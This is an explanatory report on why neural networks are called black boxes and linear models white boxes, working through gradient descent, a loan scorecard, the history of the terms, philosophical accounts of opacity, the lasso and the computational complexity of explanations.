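# Black-box and white-box models: why developers cannot read a neural network and why linear models are called transparent

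## Features, weights and training

People call a trained model a black box when they cannot tell how it gets from its input to its output, and a white box when they can. The terms come up when a model's output affects someone, such as when a bank refuses a loan or a hospital's software flags a scan. Neural networks, which power today's chatbots and image recognition, are the usual example of a black box. The usual example of a white box is a linear model, which multiplies each input by a fixed number and adds the results. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Mumuni and Mumuni, 2025), a survey of methods for explaining models, lists linear models among the most interpretable and deep neural networks, which have many layers, among the opaque ones.

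The developers of a neural network can print out every number in it, but they are often no better able than anyone else to explain why it gave a particular answer. To understand this difficulty, one has to know what those numbers are and where they come from.

### Fitting a line to seven cars

In machine learning, a model is a function that turns an input into a prediction or some other output. The input consists of features, each of which is a single quantity, such as a person's income or the number of times a word occurs in an email. The target is the quantity the model should predict. The weights are the numbers that multiply the features.

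The smallest useful case has one feature. The University of Milan's *Linear regression*, a page of course notes, takes seven cars and predicts how many miles each goes on a gallon of fuel from how heavy it is. The lightest, at 2,370 pounds, manages 24 miles; the heaviest, at 4,420 pounds, manages 14. The model is a straight line:

predicted miles per gallon = b + w × heaviness in thousands of pounds

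Here w is the weight of the feature and b is a constant, the same for every car. Machine-learning texts such as Google's *Linear regression* call the constant the "bias", which has nothing to do with prejudice. Training is the procedure that sets the values of w and b.

Training requires a measure of how wrong the model is. For a line, the common choice is the mean squared error, which is the average of the squared differences between prediction and target across all the cars. Squaring keeps overestimates from cancelling underestimates, and it gives one large error more weight than several small ones that add up to the same size.

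Training on the seven cars starts with w and b both at zero, so the model predicts zero miles per gallon for every car, and the error is 303.7. The procedure then uses calculus to find how the error would change if each number rose a little. At this starting point, the error falls at a rate of 119.7 per unit of w and 34.3 per unit of b. The procedure raises each number by a small fraction of its rate, because the rates hold only near the starting point. With a fraction of one hundredth, w becomes 1.20 and b becomes 0.34, and the error drops to 170.8. The procedure then computes new rates at the new point and takes another step.

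The first step moves w in the wrong direction, since a positive w means that heavier cars go further on a gallon, which is false of these seven cars. This happens because every prediction is far too low at first, so raising either number reduces the error. Later steps correct the slope. Over thousands of steps the numbers settle near w = −4.57 and b = 33.6, where the error is about 1.5 and no small change to either number reduces it. This training method is called gradient descent.

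### Testing on cases the model has not met

A small error on the seven cars is little evidence that a model will predict well on new cases, which is what people want it to do. A lookup table that stored the seven answers would have zero error on those cars but would be useless for an eighth. *Linear Regression*, a chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, defines the aim of training as finding the weights that give the lowest expected error on a new example.

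Developers therefore train a model on only some of their examples, then fix the weights and measure the error on the rest. If the error is small in training and large in the test, the model has fitted accidental patterns in its training examples. Developers ordinarily judge models by this test, which requires no understanding of the model. It needs only the outputs, so they can run it the same way on a straight line or on the largest neural network.

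The textbook's definition also limits the test to new examples from the same distribution as the old ones, meaning roughly the same population of cases. The car line gives a reasonable prediction of 19.9 miles per gallon for a 3,000-pound car, but it predicts about minus 3 for an 8,000-pound truck. Testing on more ordinary cars would not reveal this fault, but someone who looked at the line's two numbers would find it at once.

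### A loan model with four numbers

A linear model with several features has the same shape, with one weight for each feature. The example for the rest of these pages is an invented lender's model, of the kind that lenders call a scorecard:

score = 600 + 1.5 × income − 2 × debt − 40 × late payments

Income and debt are measured in thousands of dollars, and late payments are a count. The lender approves an application if the score is 600 or more.

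Suppose the lender had records of past borrowers, with these three features for each and a grade for how well each had repaid. The grade is the target. Training found the constant and the three weights that brought the scores closest to the grades, just as it found two numbers for the cars. The lender, rather than training, sets the cut-off by deciding how much risk to accept. The cut-off equals the constant in the formula only to keep the example simple.

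Suppose an applicant earns $50,000, owes $20,000 and has paid late once. Income adds 1.5 × 50 = 75 points, debt subtracts 2 × 20 = 40, and the late payment subtracts another 40. The score is 600 + 75 − 40 − 40 = 595, so the lender refuses the loan.

The four numbers stay the same for the next applicant, and only the features change. In every model in this report, training sets the weights once, from many examples. The model then uses those weights to compute the output for each new case, whether it is a loan application or a question typed to a chatbot.

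### From a weighted sum to a neural network

The loan model may be too rigid for a lender. It subtracts two points for each extra thousand dollars of debt, whatever the applicant's income or existing debt. Debt may matter little until it is large compared with income, and then matter a great deal, but no choice of the four numbers can make the model score applicants that way.

A neural network uses weighted sums as building blocks. Google's *Neural networks*, part of a free course, starts from a linear model with three features and adds a layer of neurons between the features and the output. Each neuron uses its own weights to compute a single number, which is a weighted sum of the features plus a constant. The output is then a weighted sum of the neurons' values instead of the features.

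By itself this achieves nothing. If a neuron computes 2 + 3x and the output is 1 plus 4 times the neuron's value, then the output is 9 + 12x, which is a linear model again. However many layers of weighted sums one stacks up, they collapse into one. The network needs a step that is not linear after each sum, and a simple and popular one replaces every negative result by zero. A neuron with three features x₁, x₂ and x₃ then computes

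h = max(0, b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃)

A neuron in a loan network might compute max(0, debt − 0.5 × income − 10), with a weight of zero on late payments. For the applicant above, the sum is 20 − 25 − 10 = −15, so the neuron's value is 0 and it has no effect on the score. The value stays at 0 until the debt passes $35,000. At a debt of $60,000 it is 25, and if the output layer gives this neuron a weight of −3, the applicant loses 75 points. For somebody who earns $100,000, the threshold is $60,000. The neuron therefore adds a bend to the model at a point that depends on both debt and income. More neurons add more bends, and a second layer, which takes the first layer's values as its inputs, combines them into shapes that are hard to picture. Deep networks repeat this pattern many times.

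Those weights were chosen by hand to make the arithmetic easy. In practice, training finds them by the same method as for the seven cars, with two changes. First, the weights start at random values, because neurons that started out identical would receive identical corrections and stay identical. Second, a weight in an early layer affects the error only through the layers after it, so the procedure works out each weight's influence backwards from the output, layer by layer. Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* describes this calculation, called backpropagation, as an application of the chain rule, the rule in calculus for one function inside another. It gives how fast the error changes as each weight in the network changes, which the cars example needed for only two numbers. The procedure usually does this on a small batch of examples, adjusts all the weights slightly, and goes on to the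 next batch.

### How many numbers

The loan model has four numbers. A practice network in Google's course, with three inputs, a single layer of four neurons and one output, has 21. Each of the four neurons has three weights and a constant, and the output has four weights and a constant. The count grows quickly as layers widen. Connecting every neuron in a layer of a thousand to every neuron in another layer of a thousand takes a million weights.

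Language models, which produce text, are far larger. Their developers count "parameters", meaning weights and constants together. *K2-Horizon* (2026) presents two open models of what it calls middling size, with 32 billion and 36 billion parameters. At the upper end, the Chinese company Moonshot AI has put the weights of its Kimi K3.1 Pro on a public website for anyone to download, as TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reports. This model has 2.8 trillion parameters, 700 billion times as many as the loan model.

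Kimi K3.1 Pro uses only some of its parameters at a time. It is a further-trained version of an earlier model, whose model card, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, describes 93 layers, most of which contain 896 separate blocks of weights called experts. For each token (a word or piece of a word), each of these layers uses 16 of its 896 experts, plus two that are always in use. About 104 billion parameters are still used for every token. The model also has components that the loan network lacks, such as attention, which lets the computation for one token draw on the tokens before it, and its non-linear step is more elaborate than max(0, z). But most of the computation still consists of layers of weighted sums with non-linear steps between them.

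### Who sets the numbers

In ordinary software, a programmer writes the rules. If a program refuses every applicant with more than two late payments, a programmer wrote that rule into the code and can be asked why. A developer who trains a model instead writes the form of the model, such as a weighted sum of three features or 93 layers of a certain design, and the procedure that trains it. Running that procedure on the data produces the weights.

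Different training data can greatly change a linear model's weight and constant, even if the developer's opinions stay the same. An exercise in Google's *Linear regression* uses the same form of model and the same measure of error as the seven-car example, but a different set of 20 cars. The best weight there is −0.797 and the best constant is 19.099, compared with −4.57 and 33.6 for the seven cars. The predicted fuel economy of a 3,000-pound car falls from 19.9 to 16.7 miles per gallon.

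Developers' accounts of their largest models show the same division of labour, in which engineers design the training procedure and the procedure sets the weights. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* attributes the model's gains to more reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the procedure shifts the weights towards whatever earned a good score. According to the post, the company's engineers improved the procedure through changes to the training framework, the simulated environments in which the model practises, the scheduling of its attempts and the checks on task quality. The post does not describe engineers choosing the values of individual weights, which would hardly be practical with trillions of them.

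Training set the weights of both the loan model and the neural network. No person chose the loan model's 1.5 or −40, yet a loan officer with the formula can tell the refused applicant where the 595 came from. The lack of a human author therefore doesn't explain why a neural network is a black box. Secrecy doesn't explain it either, since anyone with enough disk space can get all 2.8 trillion of Kimi's parameters. Only the loan model seems to let someone give a reason for its output, so explaining an output appears to require more than access to the weights.

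## What "black box" and "white box" mean

The term "black box" originally meant only that a device's contents were hidden. The historian Peter Galison traces its popularity to MIT's Radiation Laboratory, where engineers housed amplifiers, receivers and filters in black-speckled enclosures during the Second World War. An engineer wiring these units together had to know what output signal each input signal produced, but did not need to see the circuit inside.

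### From sealed equipment to software

Ashby (1956) turned this into a general problem in *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, a textbook on control and communication in machines and living things. An engineer receives a sealed box. He may apply any voltage to its input terminals and observe its output terminals, and he must work out what he can about the contents. The problem once arose literally, when a secret, sealed bomb-sight became defective and someone had to decide, without opening it, whether to return it for repair or scrap it.

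The engineer's only evidence is a record of inputs and outputs over time, which Ashby calls a protocol. For example, the record for a box that fell from a flying saucer might begin with a steady hum at 240 cycles a second, which rises to 480 when the engineer pushes a switch. The engineer can learn about the box only by rearranging this record. If two boxes give the same outputs for every input, no experiment of this kind can tell them apart, whatever they contain.

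The mathematician Norbert Wiener defined both terms in the preface to the 1961 second edition of *Cybernetics* (1948). His black box is apparatus that performs a definite operation on its input, but whose structure we may not know. His white box is apparatus that engineers have built to a known plan to produce a relation between input and output chosen in advance. Wiener used white boxes to imitate black ones. An engineer feeds the same random signal into the black box and several white boxes, then weights each white box by the average product of its output and the black box's output. The weighted sum of the white boxes then behaves like the black box.

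For example, suppose a black box takes two inputs, a and b, each of which is randomly 1 or −1. It outputs 1 for (1, 1), 5 for (1, −1), −1 for (−1, 1) and −5 for (−1, −1). One white box passes on a, another passes on b, and a third multiplies them. Multiplying the black box's output by each white box's output and averaging the results gives 3, 0 and −2. Using these averages as weights gives the sum 3a − 2ab, which reproduces all four outputs. The black box itself may contain a multiplier or only a list of four numbers. Wiener observes that the imitation can match the original's behaviour even if its internal structure is vastly different.

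By Wiener's definitions, a trained model that anyone can download isn't a black box, because people can see its structure. It isn't a white box either, because nobody set the relation between input and output beforehand. This is true of both the loan model and Kimi K3.1 Pro.

Software testers use the terms for two ways of testing a program. In black-box testing, the tester runs the program on chosen inputs and compares the outputs with what it should produce, without looking at the code. In white-box testing, the tester reads the code and chooses inputs that exercise particular parts of it. A tester can use both methods on the same program, so the terms describe how a program is tested rather than whether anyone understands it. Developers who measure a model's error on new examples are doing black-box testing, even if the model is as simple as a straight line.

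### When a fitted line counts as a black box

In system identification, the branch of engineering that builds models of physical processes from measurements, the terms mean almost the reverse of what they mean in machine learning. *System identification* (Manca, 2017), a set of course notes for chemical engineers in Milan, separates models based on physical laws, such as the conservation of mass and energy, from models based on observations and experiments. It describes a black-box model as completely independent of the physics of the process. *An Engineer-Friendly Terminology of White, Black and Grey-Box Models*, by Boos, Mälzer and colleagues, likewise describes white-box models as relying on detailed prior knowledge of the physical system.

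By this standard, a linear model fitted only to data is a black box. MathWorks' *Black-Box Modeling*, a documentation page for engineering software, includes linear models among black-box models. In one of its examples, the inputs are the current and voltage of an immersion heater, and the output is the temperature of the liquid. The page recommends multiplying current by voltage to get the heater's power, then fitting a linear model from power to temperature.

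Suppose the heater stands in two kilograms of water, runs for a minute and loses no heat to the room. Warming a kilogram of water by one degree Celsius takes about 4,186 joules, so each watt of power warms this water by 60 ÷ (2 × 4,186), or about 0.0072 degrees. An engineer who derives the 0.0072 in this way has a white-box model. A colleague might instead run the heater at ten power settings, fit a line to the readings and arrive at 0.0072 as well. In system identification, the colleague has a black-box model, although the two formulas are identical. (Many engineers would call it a grey box, because multiplying current by voltage already uses a little physics.)

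In machine learning, both formulas are white boxes because anyone can follow a single multiplication. The car line and the loan model are also white boxes in this sense, but they are black boxes when the label depends on a formula's origin, because their weights came from data rather than from a law of nature.

Conversely, a model can be built from well-known laws and still be hard for its builders to understand. In *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, Doboszewski and Elder (2026) discuss simulations of the hot plasma around Sagittarius A*, the black hole at the centre of our galaxy. These simulations start from the physics of gravity, fluids and magnetism, so they resemble the white boxes of system identification, but Doboszewski and Elder argue that they are opaque. They draw on the philosopher Eric Winsberg's account of climate models, whose makers don't always understand which features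 of a model explain its successes and failures. Boos and colleagues write that prior physical knowledge makes a model transparent and explainable. This is true of the heater, but a large simulation can combine well-understood laws in more steps than anyone can follow.

### Why a person may be unable to follow a model

In 2016 the sociologist Jenna Burrell distinguished three sources of opacity in algorithms. A company or state may keep the algorithm secret, the person looking at it may lack technical training, or its scale and character may keep even trained people from understanding it. Disclosure addresses secrecy and teaching addresses lack of training, but neither does much about scale.

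Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, describes two kinds of black box: a function too complicated for any human to comprehend, and a function that is proprietary. Rudin leaves out lack of training because the definition concerns humans in general. A model can be both complicated and proprietary, but the two conditions limit outsiders differently. If the owner of a complicated model has published it, outsiders know which features it uses and what form it has, and they can try to analyse its parts. If a model is simple but proprietary, outsiders may not even be able to run it on their own cases. Rudin believes that COMPAS, a risk score used in American courts, is a model of this second kind.

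Rudin also describes how secrecy can lead to complexity. If a model has very few terms, a competitor could use its outputs to work it out, so a company that wants to protect its model has a reason to make it more complicated than the task requires.

The philosopher Paul Humphreys, writing about computer simulation, defined a system as opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all of its "epistemically relevant elements". Zednik (2019), in *Solving the Black Box Problem*, applies this definition to machine learning. He takes these elements to be the ones the person could cite to explain the output or a step leading to it. The same model can therefore be opaque to one person but not to another, and it can stop being opaque to someone who learns more about it.

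Zednik illustrates this with a bank's system for assessing loan risk. A teller who enters an applicant's details needs to know what kind of value goes in each field and which output to pass on. An engineer who maintains the system needs to know what turns those inputs into that output. A list of weights would not help the teller much, because for many people weights are the wrong kind of element to use in an explanation.

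Humphreys added a stricter notion, essential opacity, which applies when a person cannot possibly know all the relevant elements of a system, given the kind of being that person is. Zednik explains that this impossibility is practical and depends on limited time, money and computing power. Better analysis tools could therefore make some systems less opaque, but others might stay opaque even with the best tools.

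Before Humphreys, Ashby had concluded that all real objects are black boxes, even a bicycle. The rider can see every link between pedal and wheel, but nobody sees the forces between atoms that hold the metal together. Humphreys's definition avoids this conclusion because it requires knowledge only of the "relevant" elements, which makes opacity depend on the question as well as on the person. Someone who asks why the chain slipped can ignore the atoms, but a metallurgist who asks why the crank snapped has to consider them.

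The word "all" is still somewhat too rigid. San Pedro argues in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity* that opacity comes in degrees, which suits the loan model better. A clerk who knows that each late payment lowers the score by 40 points, but doesn't know how debt affects it, can explain some refusals but not others.

Alvarado (2021), in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, raises a different objection, that accounts in Humphreys's tradition attribute opacity to the limits of the person, when some of it has other sources. This is a fair criticism of the tradition, but it doesn't require a new definition. If a model is opaque even to people with the best training and complete access, that is a good reason to look for the cause in the model.

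### Access without understanding

"Black box" can describe a person's access to a model or a model that people don't understand. Someone with black-box access sees only inputs and outputs, like a customer who types a question to a company's chatbot and reads the reply. The customer also has black-box access to a simple loan model if the lender reveals only its scores. Someone with white-box access also has the weights and can record the value of every neuron while the model runs. People may be able to inspect all of a black-box model this way and still not understand it.

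*Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (2022) grants that deep networks are fully transparent in a mathematical sense, since each step is arithmetic that anyone with the weights can repeat. It argues that nobody can know which algorithm the network carries out, because the algorithm took shape during training. Zednik observes that developers, despite having all the weights, are often the first to ask for further explanation, to show that a system does what it should or to repair it when it doesn't.

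The training procedure is easier to understand than the network it produces. *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024) points out that students in a first machine learning course often have to write their own version of backpropagation. A student can state the rule that changes each weight without being able to explain why millions of such changes produced this network and not another. This is compatible with the claim in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) that even designers with full access to the learning process might not understand how a network learns.

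In later work, Humphreys gave the opacity of deep networks its own name, "representational opacity". *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) connects it with the quantities that a network constructs during training. These may have no clear meaning for scientists in the field, even when their values can be read precisely.

### Four cases

**A secret scorecard.** Suppose a lender builds a scorecard by logistic regression, a method for yes-or-no targets such as whether a borrower repaid. The model computes a weighted sum z and converts it into a probability, with e standing for the constant 2.718:

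z = 1.2 + 0.03 × income − 0.04 × debt − 0.8 × late payments

probability of repayment = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The three weights are the loan model's weights divided by 50. For the earlier applicant, with an income of $50,000, a debt of $20,000 and one late payment, z is 1.1 and the probability is 75%. The lender approves applications when z is at least 1.2, a probability of about 77%, so it refuses this one.

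The lender's own analysts can follow every step. The applicant does not know the features, the weights or the cut-off, but disclosure would supply all of them. Even without disclosure, an outsider who knew the features and the form of the model could work out the weights if he could submit invented applications and see the probabilities. He would need four applications: one with every feature set to zero, and one for each feature with only that feature raised to 1. If he saw only approvals and refusals, he could not determine the weights from any number of applications. Ashby's limit applies because the original loan model and this one have different weights but give the same decision for every applicant.

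Now suppose the lender prints the two lines above on its website, and the refused applicant, who has never studied statistics, reads them. She can't tell how her late payment affected the result, even though nothing is hidden from her. Further disclosure would not help, but a short lesson would. So would an adviser who can read the formula and tell her that her probability would have been 87% without the late payment. The adviser needs no special access to do this, only the training that the applicant lacks.

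A user asks Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight language model, a legal question and gets a wrong answer. Because the weights are public, anyone with enough hardware can run the model again and record every intermediate number, but neither the user nor the company's engineers can tell from those numbers why the model gave that answer. Crooked Timber's *On Humphreys opacity, reverse engineering and social externalities of LLMs* (2026) similarly argues that neither users nor engineers can survey the steps behind a current language model's output in real time. A course in machine learning would only bring the user to the engineers' level of understanding. Publishing the training data could show, for example, whether the model had trained on an outdated statute, but not how it used what it had learned to produce this answer.

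Suppose a human loan officer refuses an application and says that the applicant has too much debt. The applicant does not know whether debt decided the matter, and the officer may not know either, since people are sometimes wrong about their own motives. Ashby treats a psychiatric interview as a protocol, with questions as inputs and answers as outputs. On that view, the officer's stated reason is one more output. The officer has no weights to disclose, and a brain scan would not show a list of reasons.

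The applicant can still test the reason against the officer's other decisions. If the officer approved people with the same income and more debt, debt cannot be the only reason. Zednik regards explanations of human behaviour by beliefs and desires as no less legitimate than explanations by neurons. An officer whose stated reasons are consistent with many other decisions has explained this one in a useful sense, even though nobody has traced the mechanism that produced it. A chatbot's written reasons are also outputs, and they need to be checked in the same way.

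Doboszewski and Elder focus on opacity that comes from complexity and affects all users equally, as Kimi's does. From here on, a black box is a model that is opaque even to its developer, who has the weights, training code, data and expertise. A white box is a model that such a developer can follow from input to output. The secret scorecard is therefore a white box, even though its owner keeps it hidden.

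## Three levels of transparency

Understanding how a model turns input into output can mean redoing its arithmetic, knowing what each number in it stands for, or knowing how training arrived at those numbers. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) named each of these separately because researchers kept calling models interpretable without agreeing on what the word meant.

### Simulatability, decomposability and algorithmic transparency

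A model is simulatable if a person can take the input and the weights and, in reasonable time, step through every calculation that produces the output. A loan officer can do this for the loan model in a minute with a pencil. She can check the score of 595 and work out that the applicant would have scored 635 without the late payment. Lipton concedes that "reasonable" is subjective, but he expects people's limits to differ by only several orders of magnitude, and 2.8 trillion weights is far beyond anyone's limit.

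A model is decomposable if each input, weight and calculation has an intuitive explanation. In the loan model, the −40 means that each late payment subtracts 40 points. An applicant who knows only this part of the formula can argue that 40 points is too much for one forgotten bill. Because the inputs must also be meaningful, Lipton rules out some models with anonymous or heavily engineered features. He also warns that weights can look intuitive and still be fragile, since they depend on which other features the model has.

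Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure. If we plot the error of the car line as height above a map with coordinates w and b, the surface is a single bowl, so gradient descent with small enough steps reaches the bottom from any starting point. Mathematicians can prove this for all linear models, even on data that nobody has collected yet. The bottom is a single point as long as no feature duplicates the others. (If the lender entered income once in dollars and again in thousands of dollars, training could split the weight between the two columns in infinitely many ways.) A lender who retrains the loan model every month can therefore trust the procedure to find the best weights, and if the new scores look odd, the cause must be the data or the form of the model. Deep networks have no such guarantee. Lipton calls their training methods powerful but writes that nobody can promise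 in advance that they will work on a new problem.

Human beings, he adds, have none of the three properties.

### Functional, structural and run transparency

In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, a philosophy of science paper, Creel (2020) divides transparency differently. Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm that the whole system carries out. Structural transparency is knowledge of how the program's code carries out that algorithm. Run transparency is knowledge of what happened in one run of the program, with particular hardware and data.

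For the loan model, the formula gives functional transparency, and understanding the lender's software gives structural transparency. If a clerk had attached another customer's late payment to the application, the formula and the software would both still be correct, and only someone who examined this run would discover that the score should have been 635.

Creel argues that each form of transparency can occur without the others. When cosmologists on the Dark Energy Survey computed the same function with two standard software packages and compared the results, they found coding errors that their field had not known about. They knew the algorithm, but not everything about how the code carried it out. In telescopes on high-altitude balloons, cosmic rays flip bits in the electronics, which no one could discover by studying the algorithm or the code.

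Lipton has no counterpart to run transparency because he writes about models, not the computers that run them. Creel includes both the learning algorithm and the learned model in functional transparency, though she encourages people to subdivide it. The subdivision is important for neural networks because the learning algorithm is easier to understand than the learned model.

They also disagree about what tracing a calculation achieves. Someone might trace one input to its output without understanding the rest of the program, for example when the input immediately triggers an error message. Creel therefore asks for knowledge of how the parts work together. She allows that a person with the weights could trace a small neural network neuron by neuron, but they would still not know why the network classifies well or how much each neuron contributed.

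Lipton and Creel also classify LIME differently. This method fits a small linear model to a black box's outputs near a single case. Lipton treats it as a post-hoc explanation, which he distinguishes from transparency, while Creel counts it as a type of functional transparency, although she notes that the black box never uses the linear model to make its decision. Lipton's distinction is safer when the question is how the black box itself works, because LIME's linear model, like Wiener's white boxes, only imitates the original's behaviour.

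### Lipton's argument about linear models

Lipton used his three properties to argue against the popular claim that linear models are more interpretable than deep networks. He calls it uncontroversial that linear models have the advantage in algorithmic transparency, but for the claim to hold without qualification, they would also need the advantage in the other two properties.

Simulatability, however, depends on a model's size. A linear model with enough features takes longer to work through than a compact neural network. In an earlier KDnuggets essay, *The Myth of Model Interpretability*, Lipton imagined a diabetes model with evidence spread over a million features. An explanation that named a few prominent features would leave out most of what produced the prediction.

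Decomposability depends on what the features are. Deep networks tend to take raw or lightly processed inputs, such as the pixels of an image. To match their accuracy, a linear model often needs features that engineers have built by hand. For example, a lender could compute the loan network's neuron max(0, debt − 0.5 × income − 10) in advance and add it to a linear model as a fourth feature, which would give the model the same bend. This feature still has a meaning people can understand, since it is the amount, if any, by which debt exceeds half of income plus $10,000. If the model had several hundred such features, built from one another, few people could say what any given weight stood for. Lipton suggests that developers may have to choose between a simple model with features that are hard to understand and a model that is itself hard to understand but uses simple features.

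The argument shows that a linear model can lose two of the three properties, but not that deep networks have them. Lipton's definition of decomposability covers weights and calculations as well as inputs, and a network that reads raw pixels meets only the requirement on inputs.

Räz (2022), in *ML Interpretability*, accepts that people understand a linear model less well as the number of features grows, but replies that the same is true of every kind of model. This is a good answer to the point about size, because even a small network has more parameters than a linear model with the same features, and adding features enlarges both. Lipton could still respond that engineers who wanted equal accuracy would give the linear model more features. Experiments would be needed to show how often it requires them.

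Räz is concerned with understanding a model's function, and he sets engineered features aside as a problem for people who want to use a model to understand the world. This is hard to accept, because an applicant who can't tell how her salary enters feature 37 also can't tell what the formula does with her salary.

### Four hard cases

Suppose an engineer trains a linear spam filter on the counts of 10,000 words. At ten seconds per multiplication, a person would need about 28 hours to multiply every count by its weight. But a 200-word email contains at most 200 different words, and the other counts are zero, so scoring it takes about half an hour. Lipton noticed the same gap in decision trees, where the size of the model can grow much faster than the work for one prediction. A patient person can check one of the filter's predictions but can't keep the whole filter in mind. Each weight has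 a plain meaning, which is how much one more occurrence of a word adds to the score. Training has a single best solution only if the training emails outnumber the words. With 5,000 emails, many sets of weights would fit equally well.

Researchers who study a neural network often train a linear model, called a linear probe, on the values of its neurons. They run the network on many texts, record the values in one layer, and fit the probe to predict, for example, whether each text is in French. The probe has the same form as the loan model and the same bowl-shaped error, but its features are the values of individual neurons, 4,096 of them in a layer of that size. A weight of 0.7 on neuron 212 explains little until somebody finds out what neuron 212 responds to. All 4,096 values may be nonzero, so one prediction can take more than eleven hours of arithmetic by hand, not counting the network's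 own computation of those values. The probe keeps only algorithmic transparency, so it illustrates Lipton's conclusion better than the diabetes model does.

A decision tree sorts cases with questions such as "Is the debt above $30,000?" Each answer leads to another question or to a leaf, which holds the prediction. In an evenly balanced tree with 4,096 leaves, each prediction takes 12 questions. Anyone can trace one applicant's path in a minute, and each question makes sense by itself, but nobody could take in all 4,095 questions at once. The standard training procedure picks the question that reduces the error most, repeats this within each resulting group, and then prunes the tree. Each step is easy to understand, but picking the best question each time may not give the best tree overall. Some newer methods search for a tree that is provably the best. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*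 (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) includes one of them in a comparison of sixteen interpretable methods.

The practice network with 21 numbers needs 16 multiplications to compute an output, so a person can run it on paper in a few minutes. Its inputs may be familiar quantities such as income and debt, but a trained neuron may combine them into something that has no name. Training from different random starting weights can also produce different final weights, some worse than others.

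| Model | Can a person work through one output? | Can a person grasp the whole model? | Is it decomposable? | Is it algorithmically transparent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan model, 4 numbers | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Linear model, 10,000 word counts | With patience | No | Yes | Yes, with enough emails |
| Linear probe, 4,096 neurons | No | No | No | Yes, but the network beneath it is not |
| Decision tree, 4,096 leaves | Yes | No | Yes | Partly |
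| Neural network, 21 numbers | Yes | Doubtful | Inputs only | No |

Billa and colleagues assign each method one main property: decomposability for linear models, simulatability for decision trees. This works as a rough guide to typical models, but simulatability also depends on a tree's size, since a person can keep a tree with four leaves in mind but not one with 4,096.

### Sparsity and the lasso

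The usual way to simplify a large linear model is to make it sparse by setting most of its weights to exactly zero, so that those features drop out. *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (Koriche, Lagniez and Tran, 2026) cites psychological studies in which people could hold about seven items in short-term memory and handle only four or five interacting variables. An engineer might therefore want a model that uses only the best five words out of 10,000. Trying every set of five would mean fitting more than 800 million billion models, and no known method is fast for every problem of this kind.

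The lasso avoids this search by adding a penalty to the error during training. The penalty is the sum of the absolute sizes of the weights, multiplied by a number λ that the engineer chooses. Take a single weight w with the error (w − 0.3)², so that 0.3 would be best without a penalty. With λ = 1, training minimises

(w − 0.3)² + |w|

Moving w from 0 to 0.1 lowers the error from 0.09 to 0.04 but adds a penalty of 0.1, so the total rises from 0.09 to 0.14. Any other move away from zero also raises the total, so the weight stays at exactly zero. A more useful feature, whose best weight without the penalty is 2, keeps a weight of 1.5. If the penalty were w² instead of |w|, the first weight would shrink only to 0.15 and its feature would stay in the model.

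The penalised error still has no false bottoms where training could get stuck, so the lasso keeps the main advantage of linear models. Räz names the lasso as a way to counteract the loss of interpretability in high dimensions. A person can run a spam filter by hand once the lasso has cut it from 10,000 words to 30. The lasso helps less with the probe, because its inputs are unnamed neurons even when only 30 remain. In tests on 216 datasets, Billa and colleagues found that the models built to be sparse took significantly longer to train.

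### How hard it is to compute an explanation

*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) proposes a definition of interpretability that does not depend on how long a person is willing to study a model. It calls one class of models more interpretable than another if answering questions about the decisions of its models takes less computation. The models it considers have yes-or-no features and a yes-or-no output.

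Suppose a lender gives 3 points for a steady job, 2 for owning a home and 2 for a guarantor, subtracts 4 for a late payment and 3 for high debt, and approves at 2 points or more. An applicant has a steady job and a late payment, but no home, guarantor or high debt. She has −1 points, so the lender refuses her. She might ask for several kinds of explanation:

- **The smallest change that would reverse the decision.** A computer can rank the features by how many points a change would gain and start at the top. Removing the late payment gains 4 points, which is enough.
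- **The smallest sufficient reason,** meaning the fewest facts that settle the decision whatever the other features are. The late payment is not sufficient, since with a home and a guarantor she would reach 3 points. The late payment and the lack of a home are sufficient together, because the most she could then have is 1. The same ranking finds this answer.
- **A count.** Of the 16 combinations of the other four features, how many lead to approval for someone with a late payment? Here only one does. Ranking no longer gives the answer, and each additional feature doubles the number of combinations.

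Computer scientists classify such problems by how fast the work grows with the size of the input. A problem in P has a method whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the size, and these problems count as easy. For a problem in NP, a computer can quickly check a proposed solution but may struggle to find one. For a problem in coNP, it can quickly check a counterexample. The class Σ₂ᵖ includes problems for which even checking a proposed solution can be as hard as anything in coNP, and #P consists of problems that ask for the number of solutions. The hardest problems in a class are "complete" for it. Complete problems in these four classes have no fast method unless P equals NP, which most researchers doubt. The results of Barceló and colleagues are as follows:

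| Question | Linear model | Decision tree | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest change | P | P | NP-complete |
| Is a given reason sufficient? | P | P | coNP-complete |
| Smallest sufficient reason | P | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Count | #P-complete | P | #P-complete |

The ranking method fails for a neural network because the effect of changing one feature depends on the others. Counting is also hard for linear models, but less so. A fast method can approximate the count for a linear model to any desired accuracy, and a fast exact method exists if the weights are small whole numbers, as on a typical scorecard. Under standard assumptions, neither method exists for networks. Barceló and colleagues also found, under a further assumption, that the smallest change is harder to compute for networks with 36 layers than for networks with six.

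These results describe the worst case as models grow. With 20 yes-or-no features there are only about a million combinations, so a computer can try them all on any small network. An answer that is quick to compute can still be useless to a person. If researchers recorded each neuron as on or off, a computer could quickly find the smallest sufficient reason for a probe's output, but that reason would be a list of unnamed neurons. Barceló and colleagues don't present their measure as definitive.

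Later work has complicated the ranking of models without reversing these results. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (Bassan, Amir and Katz, 2024) examines which features are enough to settle the decision for every possible input. For linear models this question is coNP-complete, although it is easy for a single input. A small weight matters only if some combination of the other features brings the total close to the cut-off. For example, if all the other weights and the cut-off are even numbers, a feature worth one point never changes a decision. For decision trees, by contrast, finding the smallest set of features that settles the decision is easy for all inputs together but NP-complete for a single input.

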